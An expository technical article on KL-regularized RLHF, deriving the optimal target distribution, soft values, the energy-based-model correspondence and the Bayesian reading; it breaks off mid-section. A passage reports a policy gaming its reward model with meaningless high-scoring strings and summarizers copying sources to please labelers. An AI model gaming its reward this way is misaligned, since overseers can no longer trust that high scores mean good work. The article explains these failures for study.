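# KL-regularized RLHF as a globally normalized target distribution: does training give a language model a sequence-level utility?

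## How language models assign probability to whole responses, and how preferences train them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate more highly. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices and outputs a numerical score (the reward) for any response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI later used a larger version of the method for InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models from 2022.

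The reward in RLHF is a number given to a finished text, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to the next token. Most of the theory of RLHF concerns how that reward relates to those probabilities.

### From next tokens to whole responses

The small pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

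p(v | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_w exp(ℓ_w)

where ℓ_v is the logit of token v and w runs over the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because the constant cancels. Only differences matter: a token whose logit is higher by 1 is e (about 2.7) times as probable.

To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. A response y is the complete sequence, that last token included. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole:

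π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1 … y_{T−1})

The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) give a small example. If a model assigns probability 0.04 to "The" as the first word, 0.13 to "best" after it and 0.22 to stopping there, the response "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. The probability of a real response is a product of hundreds of factors and is tiny, so people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

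The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next symbol. π also defines a distribution over complete responses, so one can equally well treat the whole response as a single action.

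### Local and global normalization

A model of the kind just described is locally normalized: its next-token probabilities sum to one at every step. A globally normalized model starts from the other end. Take any function that scores complete sequences, exponentiate the scores, and divide once by the sum over all possible sequences. Cotterell and colleagues write the definition with an energy function E, following a convention from statistical mechanics in which low energy means high probability:

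p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z,  with Z = Σ_{y'} exp(−E(y'))

Such models are therefore also called energy-based models, and the sum Z is called the partition function. If a higher score is better, as with a reward, the score corresponds to the negative of the energy.

A two-token example shows the difference. Suppose every response is "red" or "blue" followed by "wine" or "sky", and then the text ends. The weights below are exponentiated scores.

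| Response | Weight | Probability | Weight after a change | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red wine | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.25 |
| red sky | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| blue wine | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| blue sky | 3 | 0.30 | 13 | 0.65 |

The weights initially sum to 10. A locally normalized model gives the same distribution if it assigns 0.6 to "red" and 0.4 to "blue", then 5/6 to "wine" after "red" and 3/4 to "sky" after "blue". Suppose we raise the weight of "blue sky" from 3 to 13. In the globally normalized model, this single edit changes the probability of every response and raises the chance that the text opens with "blue" from 0.4 to 0.7. In the locally normalized model, raising the logit of "sky" after "blue" can only bring the probability of "blue sky" up towards 0.4, because the first step still gives "blue" 0.4. To reach 0.65, the first-step logits must change too, by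 an amount that depends on everything that could follow. A related problem is known as label bias in older work on sequence labelling.

The right first-step values always exist, however. Cotterell and colleagues prove that every distribution over finite strings has a locally normalized form. Their construction uses the prefix probability, the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. The probability of the next token is the prefix probability with that token added, divided by the prefix probability without it. In the example, "blue" has prefix probability 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.7, so "sky" after "blue" has probability 0.65/0.7, or about 0.93. Multiplying the next-token probabilities cancels the intermediate prefix probabilities and leaves exactly the probability of the whole string.

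So in principle, locally and globally normalized models can describe the same distributions over finite strings, but global normalization takes far more computation. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote continuations of 24 tokens. Local normalization takes 24 sums of 50,257 terms each, while the global sum, Z, over all 24-token sequences has roughly 10^113 terms. Cotterell and colleagues note that no general-purpose algorithm computes Z, that sampling is similarly intractable, and that Z may be infinite over strings of unbounded length.

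Local normalization also has a smaller defect. A model can be normalized at every step and still not be a distribution over finite texts, because some probability goes to texts that never end. Cotterell and colleagues describe a two-letter model that, at each step, writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts an endless run of "b". The total probability of its finite strings is only 1/3. A cap on length removes the problem, which plays no further part in the argument.

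### Choice among options

Economists and psychologists use the same exponentiate-and-divide formula to describe how people choose. Under the Luce choice rule, which goes back to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959, the probability of choosing option i from a menu A is

P(i | A) = exp(u_i) / Σ_{j in A} exp(u_j)

where u_i is the utility of option i. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that it is equivalent to what economists call the multinomial logit model. Choice is random here, but in an orderly way, since better options win more often and the size of the utility gap fixes how much more often.

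The distinctive property of the Luce rule is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds between two options are exp(u_i − u_j), whatever else is on the menu. If tea is chosen over coffee three to one when those are the only drinks, the rule requires the same odds after someone adds juice. On one fixed menu, the rule can fit any set of positive probabilities by setting each utility to the logarithm of the observed probability. The assumption constrains choices when the menu changes, and there it can be wrong. In the textbook counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The rule now gives each vehicle a probability of one third, although the commuter presumably still takes the car half the time. The same problem arises for text, since almost any response has a great many near-paraphrases.

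The softmax is a Luce rule with tokens as options and logits as utilities. A globally normalized model applies the same rule to complete responses.

When there are only two options, the Luce rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is usually used to rank players from match results. In the notation of *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), each player has a positive ability w, and player i beats player j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). If we define a player's utility as u = log w, the log-odds that i beats j are u_i − u_j. A player whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose utility is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Multiplying every ability by the same positive number adds the same constant to every utility and leaves all predictions unchanged, so match results cannot determine the absolute level of a utility.

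### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that produced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

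The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. From every pair within a ranking, a reward model r(x, y) learned by minimizing the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the response the contractor ranked higher, y_l the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward as utility. Ziegler and colleagues had asked people for the best of four continuations instead, and their loss is the Luce rule on a menu of four. The freedom to add a constant carries over: Ouyang and colleagues point out that shifting the reward does not alter the loss, and they set the level by convention, so that the contractors' own answers score zero on average. Strictly, comparisons within a prompt leave a separate constant free for every prompt.

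Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people to rate responses from 1 to 10, but found that two good labelers would often use the scale differently and that scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons avoid these problems, but people still disagree. In the InstructGPT data, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement as a small utility gap. If 73 people in 100 favour one response, the fitted gap is about 1, whether each person is wavering or the population consists of two camps with firm and opposite views. The single utility in the reward model is therefore partly an assumption of the fitting method, made before any language model has trained on it.

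In the last stage the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards tokens that led to more reward than expected, while limiting the size of each update. The aim is to maximize

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

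KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because the average is taken over responses from the first distribution. Moving from the first column of probabilities in the red-and-blue table to the second gives a divergence of 0.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near 6 or 10 nats. At 10 nats, the typical sampled continuation is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before training.

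The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. For one news-summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1, on a scale where the rewards of outputs from the model before RLHF have a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, making a summary ten times as probable as before adds a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 units of reward.

### Why the penalty is there

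Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, since any probability on the second-best response lowers the average reward.

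The reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores mean little outside that range. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which scored well but were meaningless. They give another reason for the penalty in their style tasks. The labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the outputs coherent and relevant, which in effect made it part of the task's definition.

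A coding error in the same project showed the separate effects of the two terms. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told labelers to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until the run had ended.

The KL penalty cannot correct a reward that is wrong on ordinary text. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labelers who checked mainly for copying could work faster. Some RLHF objectives also include more than the reward and the KL penalty. The standard InstructGPT models have a third term for training on ordinary pretraining text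 during the last stage, which was added to limit declines in performance on other language tasks.

### Whole responses and single tokens

Both terms of the objective apply to complete responses. People compare complete responses, and the reward model scores them. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a time step but give a reward only for the entire summary. Ouyang and colleagues apply the KL penalty at each token, but by the chain rule these penalties add up to the log-ratio for the whole response. The objective's exact optimum is a globally normalized distribution over responses.

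However, training changes a network that outputs logits only for the next token. The network has no output for the value of a finished response, and it never sums over the responses it might have written. In what sense, then, does a model trained this way have preferences over responses?

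## The optimal KL-penalized policy and its exact next-token form

The KL-penalized objective has an exact optimum, a distribution over complete responses that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The chain rule converts this distribution into next-token probabilities. These depend on the value of an unfinished response, which neither the reward model nor the reference model outputs. People accept this mathematics even when they disagree about what RLHF does to a model's preferences.

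### The target distribution for one prompt

Fix a prompt x and leave it out of the notation. Let β be positive, and let responses have a maximum length, so that there are finitely many of them. For now, π can be any distribution over these responses, whether or not a network could produce it. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the problem by merging the two sums. Both sums weight each response by π(y), and r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

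J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The product in square brackets gives every response a weight, but the weights do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), makes them a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the target distribution. Writing Z π*(y) in place of the bracket gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on π, so changing π can affect only the second term. That term is zero only when π = π*, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π*.

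The identity also implies that a policy's objective value is below the maximum by exactly β times the policy's divergence from π*, so maximizing the objective means bringing the policy closer to π*. This divergence is different from the penalty in the original objective, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, derive the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier and show that it is unique because the objective is strictly concave. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every response. This quantity is the response's reward minus a penalty for how much more probable the response has become than it was under π_ref. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

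Suppose, for example, that every response has two tokens, first A or B and then c or d, and that the reference gives each of the four responses probability 1/4. Let β be 1. The rewards are 0 for Ac, log 3 (about 1.10) for Ad, and log 4 (about 1.39) for both Bc and Bd, so exp(r/β) is 1, 3, 4 and 4. Z is the average of these values, which is 3, so the target probabilities are 1/12 for Ac, 1/4 for Ad, and 1/3 each for Bc and Bd. The table compares the target with two other policies.

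| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Target | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Bc and Bd only, half each | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The last two columns add up to log Z = 1.10 in every row. The third policy has the highest reward but does worse on the objective than no training, because at β = 1 the KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

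Even so, the third policy's shortfall is modest, given that it never produces two of the four responses. The divergence KL(π ‖ π*) averages over the policy's own responses, so omitting a response increases it only through the extra probability the policy puts on other responses. The third policy leaves out a third of the target's probability, which makes the divergence log 1.5, or about 0.41. But the divergence can grow without limit when a policy puts substantial probability on a response the target almost excludes.

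The derivation requires the reference's support to contain the support of the policies under comparison (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If the reference gives a response probability zero, so does π*, whatever the reward. A softmax with finite logits never outputs an exact zero, so a language model meets this condition in theory, but a response can still be out of reach in practice. With β at 0.1, a response that is 10^40 times less probable than an ordinary answer under the reference needs a reward about 9.2 higher to be equally probable under π*. In Ziegler and colleagues' setup, this would be more than nine standard deviations of the reward.

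Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change the target, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the reward only up to such a function, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the optimum. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number also leaves the target unchanged. DPO works by inverting the formula to get a reward from a policy.

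In the terms of energy-based models, the reward is the negative energy and the reference is the base measure, as Tan and Hong (2025) call it in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. They stress that this form comes from the objective, not from PPO or any other algorithm. That is correct, so the result describes only the optimum. Nobody finds π* by listing responses, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as one approximate optimizer for the objective.

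### What β does to the target

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = ( π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ) × exp( (r(y_1) − r(y_2)) / β )

When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for any pair, and the target is nearly the reference. As β approaches zero, any difference in reward produces increasingly large odds in favor of the higher-reward response, and the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. The table shows the target for the four-response example at three values of β.

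| Response | Reward | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.0000005 |
| Ad | 1.10 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.027 |
| Bc | 1.39 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.486 |
| Bd | 1.39 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.486 |

The maximum of the objective, β log Z, also changes with β. It is 0.98 for β = 10, 1.10 for β = 1 and 1.32 for β = 0.1. As β grows, it approaches the average reward of the reference model's responses (0.97 here), and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the best available reward (1.39).

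The limit of small β differs slightly from having no penalty. As Korbak and colleagues observed, without the penalty an optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses but can divide it among ties in any way. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that an unregularized problem always has a deterministic optimum, so a policy that always wrote Bc would be optimal. An arbitrarily small penalty restores the even split between Bc and Bd.

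*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, the unique KL-penalized optimum does too, so it cannot be deterministic. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself, and treats the KL term as a counterweight that works only with careful tuning. The last column of the table is consistent with both. Ac keeps a probability of about one in two million, which satisfies the theorem, but a user would practically never see it. The guarantee of positive probability is therefore weak, and how far the policy collapses depends mostly on the size of β relative to the gaps in reward.

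### The reference model's share of the score

Taking logarithms turns the target into a sum:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training that preserves the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. The normalizing constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so a response's rank under the target policy π* depends only on the sum of its reward divided by β and its log-probability under the reference policy. If we read π* as a Luce choice rule over all possible responses, this sum is the response's utility.

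The total therefore includes the reference model's tendencies, even those that no labeler ever judged. If β = 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reward alone would make the first answer e (about 2.7) times as probable as the second. But if the reference model produces the second answer ten times as often as the first, the target still gives it about 3.7 times the first answer's probability. This is the objective's optimum, so even with a perfectly trained model, one has to divide out the reference probabilities to recover the reward ranking from output frequencies.

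*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the negative KL divergence into the sum of the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its responses are, and the average log-probability of those responses under the reference model. So the objective favours varied responses and responses that are likely under the reference model, as well as high reward.

The reference also helps with a problem that the Luce rule has with near-duplicates, where a second bus of a different colour takes probability from the car. Consider any set C of responses, such as all the ways of wording "yes". Summing the target over the set gives

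π*(C) = π_ref(C) × (average of exp(r/β) over C) / Z

where the average weights each response by its reference probability. If all the wordings earn the same reward, the total for "yes" depends on that reward and on how often the reference says yes in any form. The number of wordings drops out. A Luce rule that used r/β alone as the utility would treat each wording as one more option, and a meaning with a thousand wordings would get a thousand shares. This protection is only as good as the assumption of equal rewards. If the reward model has a quirk that favours one wording, the average is dominated by that wording when β is small.

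### From whole responses to next tokens

The formula for π*(C) holds for every set of responses, including the set of all responses that begin with a given partial response s. Define the soft value of s as

V(s) = β log E_{y∼π_ref(·|s)}[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model would complete s. A finished response leaves nothing to average, so its soft value is its reward. Before the first token, the average covers all responses and V equals β log Z. With this definition, the formula for sets becomes

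π*(s) = π_ref(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z

where π*(s) and π_ref(s) are prefix probabilities. A next-token probability is one prefix probability divided by another, as in the construction by Cotterell and colleagues. Write s+v for the partial response s with the token v added. In the division, Z cancels:

π*(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) exp( (V(s+v) − V(s)) / β )

This exact next-token form of the target has the same shape as the formula for whole responses, with the change in soft value in place of the reward. A token that leaves the soft value unchanged keeps its reference probability, and one that raises it by β becomes e times as probable as under the reference model. When we multiply the next-token probabilities along a complete response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the reference probability of the response times exp((r(y) − β log Z)/β), which is π*(y).

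The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, and this requirement links the value of each partial response to the values one token later:

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_v π_ref(v | s) exp(V(s+v)/β)

This equation is the soft Bellman recursion. In the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming, the value of a position is the value of the best position reachable from it. The soft version replaces this maximum with an exponential average, which approaches the maximum as β goes to zero and the plain average as β grows. One solves it backwards from the finished responses, whose values are given by their rewards. The recursion then gives the value of every text one token short of the maximum length, then of every text two tokens short, and so on back to the prompt, where the value is β log Z. For a real vocabulary this calculation is far too long to carry out, but it defines every V(s)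 exactly.

The formulas assume that the reward is given only at the end of the sequence, which is the usual practice according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), penalizing each token's divergence is equivalent to penalizing the divergence over complete sequences when there is no discounting, meaning that later tokens count as much as earlier ones. RLHF does not use discounting, but many other applications of reinforcement learning do, and there the two penalties would differ.

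The soft value V(s) is also the largest value of the objective that any policy can achieve from the partial response s onwards, which explains why it belongs in the formula. Completing s is a smaller version of the original problem, with the same reward, penalty and reference. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes V(s) as the regularized value function of the optimal policy, which is the expected future reward minus the expected future penalties.

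The soft value of an opening can be far above the reference model's average reward after it. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference, after a certain opening, writes an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.01, but the soft value is 0.54. A second opening that always leads to a reward of 0.5 has a soft value of 0.5, so the target favours the first opening by a factor of about 1.5, other things being equal. This preference involves little risk, because after the first opening the target writes the excellent answer 99.6% of the time. Most of the gap between 1 and 0.54 comes from the KL penalty for making a rare continuation common.

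### What goes wrong without the soft value

In the four-response example, the reward arrives only at the last token, so one shortcut is to reweight that token by the reward and leave the first token alone. A and B then keep their reference probabilities of 1/2 each. After A, the weights 1 and 3 give c a probability of 1/4 and d a probability of 3/4. After B, the weights 4 and 4 give each last token a probability of 1/2.

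| Response | exp(r/β) | Target | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 1 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| Ad | 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Bc | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Bd | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The most common output is now Ad, which the reward ranks below both B responses. The division at the second step causes this. After B, both tokens are equally good, so normalizing removes the information that both are very good. After A, d is better than a poor alternative, so normalizing gives it a high probability. This is the same defect as the label bias in the red-and-blue example.

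The missing factor comes from the soft value of the first token. The average of exp(r/β) is 2 after A, 4 after B, and 3 overall, so the exact formula multiplies the probability of A by 2/3 and that of B by 4/3, which makes them 1/3 and 2/3. The second-token probabilities were already right, so multiplying the entries in the last column by the same two factors gives the target exactly.

The shortcut scores 1.04 on the objective, compared with 0.97 for the untrained reference and 1.10 for the target, so it closes a little over half of the gap between them. A policy can thus come fairly close to the target in KL divergence and still get the order of its most likely outputs wrong. This matters for inferring preferences from what a model writes most often.

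Another shortcut does look ahead, but it uses a plain average of the reward instead of the soft value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steers a fixed model during generation by combining its logits with a value function, which predicts the expected reward if the reference model wrote the rest. In the example, this average is 0.55 after A and 1.39 after B, while the soft values are 0.69 and 1.39. With the same β, the first token would be A with probability 0.30 instead of 0.33. The average is too low for A because it is computed as if the reference model, which picks c half the time, would continue the text, although the steered model will mostly avoid c. The error is small here but would be much larger for the opening with the rare excellent answer, where the average is 0.01 and the soft value is 0.54. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* notes that its token-by-token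 formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF and DPO.

### A one-to-one correspondence

The conversion works for any sequence-level score, not only for the reward in RLHF. Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove this in a general form in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (December 2025, revised May 2026), where "autoregressive" means writing one token at a time.

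They begin with distributions that give positive probability to every response up to some maximum length, and convert them into next-token probabilities with the same prefix-probability construction as Cotterell and colleagues. Multiplying the next-token probabilities recovers the original distribution. Each sequence-level distribution therefore has exactly one next-token form, and each next-token model that always stops by the maximum length has exactly one sequence-level distribution.

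Their main proposition concerns the scores behind the probabilities. On one side is an energy-based model, whose score for a response is a sum of amounts r(s, v), one for each token v added to the text s. This loses no generality, since a reward for the whole response can sit entirely on the last token. On the other side is an ordinary language model with logits q(s, v). The two assign the same probability to every response if

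q(s, v) = r(s, v) when v ends the response

q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V_q(s+v) otherwise

where V_q(s) = log Σ_v exp(q(s, v)) is the logarithm of the softmax's own denominator after the text s. The logit of a token must contain the score that the token earns at once and also the log-denominator of the step after it, which contains the one after that, and so on to the end. At the prompt, V_q equals the logarithm of the partition function.

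The reverse direction subtracts V_q(s+v) from each logit, which takes little compute. The forward direction requires a sum over all continuations, and the compute this takes matters for what real networks can do. In an appendix, Blondel and colleagues add a reference model and set β to 1. The sum in V_q then becomes an average over the reference model's next tokens, and the correspondence becomes the soft Bellman recursion above, with r/β as the score.

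The soft Bellman equation is easier to solve for text than in reinforcement learning generally, where an agent can return to an earlier state. The value of a state may then depend on itself, and the usual proof that a solution exists relies on discounting the future. In text, each token makes the response longer and every partial response has exactly one history, so the recursion ends after a fixed number of steps and gives an explicit answer. The score from the tokens so far is a common factor in all continuations, so it cancels and has no separate influence on the next choice.

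Adding a constant to all the logits after some text s leaves the policy unchanged, but in the reverse calculation it shifts score from the token that led to s onto the tokens that follow. In the running example, we gave the response Ad a reward of 0 for A and log 3 for d. If we instead use the logarithm of each token's target probability over its reference probability, we get log(2/3) for A and log(3/2) for d. The total for Ad falls from log 3 to 0. The totals for the other three responses also fall by log 3, so the target does not change. The policy and the reference together therefore determine the reward of each whole response, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how that reward is divided among its tokens.

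Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model can look ahead if it learns the right logits. They prove the exact correspondence "in function space", meaning for a model that could store a separate number for every possible text and next token. One limitation they list is that the logits must both represent the immediate score and summarize all possible futures, using only the text so far. A sequence-level target and a next-token policy are therefore compatible in principle. The four-response shortcut is a next-token policy too, and by the theorem it also corresponds to a sequence-level score, though not to the reward that people wanted.

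### Where the formulas come from

All of this mathematics is older than RLHF. Reinforcement-learning researchers developed the soft value and its recursion for agents that receive a bonus for random behaviour, measured by entropy. *DPO Meets PPO* traces this setting to work by Williams and Peng in 1991 and by Brian Ziebart in 2010. Ziebart and colleagues had already used maximum entropy in 2008 for the inverse problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* points out that the KL-penalized objective becomes Ziebart's entropy-regularized one when the reference chooses uniformly among actions. A language model's reference is very far from uniform, so its probabilities strongly affect the target.

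A second line of work, control as inference, reaches the same formulas by treating reward as evidence about what an optimal agent would do. Blondel and colleagues cite, among others, papers by Attias (2003) and Toussaint (2009) and a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine that Korbak and colleagues also build on. Rafailov and colleagues credit the closed form of the optimum to a third group of papers, beginning with Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on robot control.

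Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced the penalty to the training of sequence models in 2017, when they used it to fine-tune sequence generators and called the method "conservative fine-tuning". By 2019 they were applying it to dialogue and calling it KL-control. That same year, Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward learned from human comparisons.

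## The view that training approximates a target distribution

The formula for the target distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalizes. Korbak and colleagues argue that it should be understood this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They see RLHF as approximating that posterior, and they doubt that reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for understanding it.

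### The reward as evidence

To treat the reward as evidence, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes/no variable O, for "optimal", and set p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)), with β equal to 1. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the reward must be zero or negative. A bounded reward can be made to satisfy this by subtracting a constant, which leaves the target unchanged.

In their example, r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Conditioning on O = 1 then gives the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other 30%, the posterior makes the first three times as probable as the second. Z is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive.

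The posterior is usually too complicated to compute. Variational inference, a standard statistical technique, instead searches for the closest distribution within a manageable family, such as the policies that one network can represent. It does this by maximizing the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the evidence. Here that log-probability is log Z, the lower bound is the KL-penalized objective divided by β, and the gap between them is KL(π ‖ π*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the KL penalty as a structural part of the inference problem rather than an ad hoc regularizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that the same mathematical argument justifies variational inference in general.

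### Distribution collapse

Without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only top-scoring responses, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They argue that this happens because the objective mistakenly treats the language model as a policy, which should pick the best action, instead of a generative model, which should represent a range of texts.

Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for seeking only the best translation or summary, but point out that a full distribution also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty. In addition, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can do better.

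If we count r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, RLHF maximizes expected reward. This reward is odd because it falls for a given response as the policy makes that response more likely. Korbak and colleagues say that the label "reinforcement learning" is correct for this choice of reward but doesn't justify the choice. Bayes' rule does provide a reason for choosing this reward.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

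The Bayesian account splits alignment into modelling, which means choosing the distribution the model should have, and inference, which means sampling from that distribution. Either can fail on its own, because the target may not reflect what people want, or the trained network may be far from a target that does.

Fine-tuning is one method of inference, and rejection sampling is another. Rejection sampling leaves the reference model unchanged and discards unsuitable outputs. If the reward is never positive, keeping each sample y with probability exp(r(y)/β) yields exact draws from π*, with an average of 1/Z attempts per accepted sample. The trained policy approximates this same distribution, but few people would say that filtering gave the reference model new goals.

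Nor does the target have to come from a graded reward. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. Let b(y) be 1 if a response contains no curse and 0 if it contains one, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z

Responses with curses get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities, so there is no pressure towards the cleanest possible response. If the reference model curses in 2% of its responses, Z is 0.98, and every clean response becomes about 1.02 times as probable as before.

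This is the simplest case of generative distributional control, a framework that Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman published in 2021. The framework can also constrain the distribution of outputs as a whole, for instance by requiring that half of all generated biographies mention a woman. The target is then π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)) / Z, where φ(y) is 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, and the programmer adjusts λ until the proportion is one half.

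*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) states that reward maximization cannot define a requirement on how often a feature appears across texts, because a reward applies to one text at a time. That is true of a reward fixed in advance. But once λ is known, the target is exactly the optimum of a KL-penalized objective with reward λφ(y) and β = 1. Suppose half of biographies must mention women, and φ(y) is 1 for a biography that does and 0 otherwise. If the reference model mentions women in 10% of biographies, λ is log 9, or about 2.2. At 30%, λ is 0.85, and at 60% it is −0.41, so mentioning a woman lowers the reward.

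The programmer wants the same thing in all three cases and has no view on whether any single biography should mention a woman. The number in the exponent only corrects the reference model's frequencies. So a sequence-level score can determine the whole distribution without measuring how good anyone thinks a response is.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

RLHF minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over responses from the policy π, whereas distributional control minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over responses from the target π*.

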